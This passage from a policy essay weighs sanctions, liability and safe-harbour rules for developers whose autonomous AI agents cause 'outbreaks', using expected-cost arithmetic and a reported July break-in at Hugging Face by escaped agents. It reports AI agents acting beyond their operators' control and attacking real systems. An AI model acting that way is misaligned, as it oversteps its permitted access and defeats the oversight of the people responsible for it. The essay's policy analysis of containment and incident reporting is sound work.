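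The EU could list the unit and its commanders under its cyber regime, but asset freezes on intelligence officers have not stopped Russia or Iran from carrying out cyberattacks. Export controls on chips and wider economic measures would put more pressure on the state, but would also cost the countries imposing them more. If the agents cut off power to millions of people or killed anyone, governments would also have to decide whether the state had used force, and sanctions would be a small part of the response.

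The most urgent demand is for information on how to stop the agents. Just Security warns that agents sent to attack real targets could set off a military confrontation if their operators lost control of them. A sanctions listing may therefore be worth delaying for a few days if the responsible state is providing that information.

### Does the threat of sanctions make care worthwhile?

A careless company did not choose to attack anyone, so the earlier condition for when an attack pays does not apply to it. It did choose how much to spend on preventing an outbreak. The threat of sanctions alone makes a safeguard worth buying if

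(p₀ − p₁) × q × L > S

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of an outbreak without the safeguard, p₁ is the yearly chance with it, q is the chance that an outbreak leads to a listing, L is the listing's cost to the company, and S is the safeguard's yearly cost.

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the risk of an outbreak from 2% to 1%. If a listing is 50% likely after an outbreak and would cost the company $4 billion, the safeguard saves

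0.01 × 0.5 × $4 billion = $20 million a year

These figures are invented, but changing them would not affect the result much. The company would lose $30 million a year by buying the safeguard. Even if every outbreak led to a listing, it would save only $40 million. At the original odds, a listing would have to cost $10 billion before the safeguard paid for itself.

The safeguard may still be well worth having, even though the company does not bear most of the damage it would prevent. If an outbreak would do $20 billion of damage to other people, lowering the annual risk by one percentage point prevents $200 million of expected damage a year, four times the safeguard's cost.

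Governments could strengthen the incentive by promising not to list companies that had installed the safeguard. A company without it would face expected sanctions of 0.02 × 0.5 × $4 billion = $40 million a year. Installing it would save that whole amount, double the saving without the promise, and the safeguard would pay for itself once the chance of a listing passed 62.5%. Slabe's reasonable-precautions defence would have a similar effect in criminal law. But officials would have to decide which safeguards are good enough, in a field where the standards are still changing.

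Liability can make up the difference. If an outbreak would also cost the company $3 billion in damages and lost customers, the safeguard would save another $30 million a year. Together with the original $20 million, that just covers the safeguard's cost. A single $20 million penalty under the AI Kill Switch Act would add only $200,000 a year, even if every outbreak led to one.

The threat also affects companies unequally. A large developer with customers across Europe might lose $4 billion, but a startup with no foreign business would lose very little. A company that has only $500 million can lose at most $500 million, however much damage its agents do.

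### Would companies hide outbreaks?

The main objection to sanctioning careless developers is that they would stop admitting to outbreaks. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agents had done but did not know whose they were until OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search about 141,000 test records and report incidents that nobody outside the company had noticed. A company that expected to be sanctioned for what it found might not have searched.

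Suppose a company discovers that its agents have caused an outbreak. It thinks that outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out if it keeps quiet. As before, a listing would cost $4 billion, and the government lists half of the companies it knows to be responsible. The expected cost is

- 0.5 × $4 billion = $2 billion if the company owns up;
- 0.3 × 0.5 × $4 billion = $600 million if it keeps quiet.

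The company saves $1.4 billion by staying silent, but its silence may let the agents spread for longer, because the developer often knows best how to stop them.

Listing a company under sanctions could hinder containment even after it has admitted responsibility. OpenAI and Hugging Face were working together within days. If the developer had been a foreign company on the SDN List, Hugging Face might have needed a licence to work with it, and American cloud and security companies might have stopped serving the developer when it most needed them.

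A government could respond with a safe harbour, promising lighter treatment to companies that report quickly and help. In the example, reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent if it cuts the chance of a listing from 50% to below 15%. If the government also promises to list every company it catches hiding an outbreak, the expected cost of silence doubles to $1.2 billion, and the safe harbour only has to cut the chance to below 30%. Britain already applies a mild form of safe harbour to ransom payments.

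The reporting deadline has to match how fast the agents act. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), but the Hugging Face break-in was over in less than three. Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes 24 hours from discovery. A government agency would then coordinate containment if necessary, investigate the cause and require developers to fix it. This order is sensible because it puts containment before blame. But Ortega's scheme covers only models released to the public, so it would have missed the July break-in, which happened during an internal test.

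A safe harbour should also allow for honest mistakes. Anthropic's first explanation was wrong, and the company corrected it only after weeks of analysis. If a company could lose its protection over a mistaken early report, its lawyers would advise it to say as little as possible. Companies could also become less open with outside investigators. Anthropic has given the research organisation METR wide access to its records and staff, but it might give less if the findings could be used to support sanctions.

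The other reply is that a government could delay the listing, announcing that a freeze will start in 14 days unless the company stops the agents and hands over its logs. A hacker would use the notice to empty the account. A large AI company could also move its cash, but it could not move its European customers, so most of what it stands to lose would still be at risk when the freeze began.

The objection therefore applies mainly to companies in cooperative countries, because criminal groups and hostile states would rarely have reported an outbreak anyway. Its strength also depends on how openly companies report when they face no threat of sanctions, and their record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts, but Google, which was not facing sanctions either, said nothing in public for weeks. Google says the affected companies were told and no damage was done.

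A generous safe harbour weakens the incentive to take care. If every company reports and only 10% of outbreaks lead to a listing, the $50 million safeguard saves $4 million a year in expected sanctions instead of $20 million. Governments cannot use the same threat to reward both taking care and reporting outbreaks. Since avoided sanctions alone would not cover the cost of the safeguard in either case, it makes more sense to rely on liability and safety rules to encourage care, and to keep sanctions for companies that hide an outbreak or refuse to help stop it.
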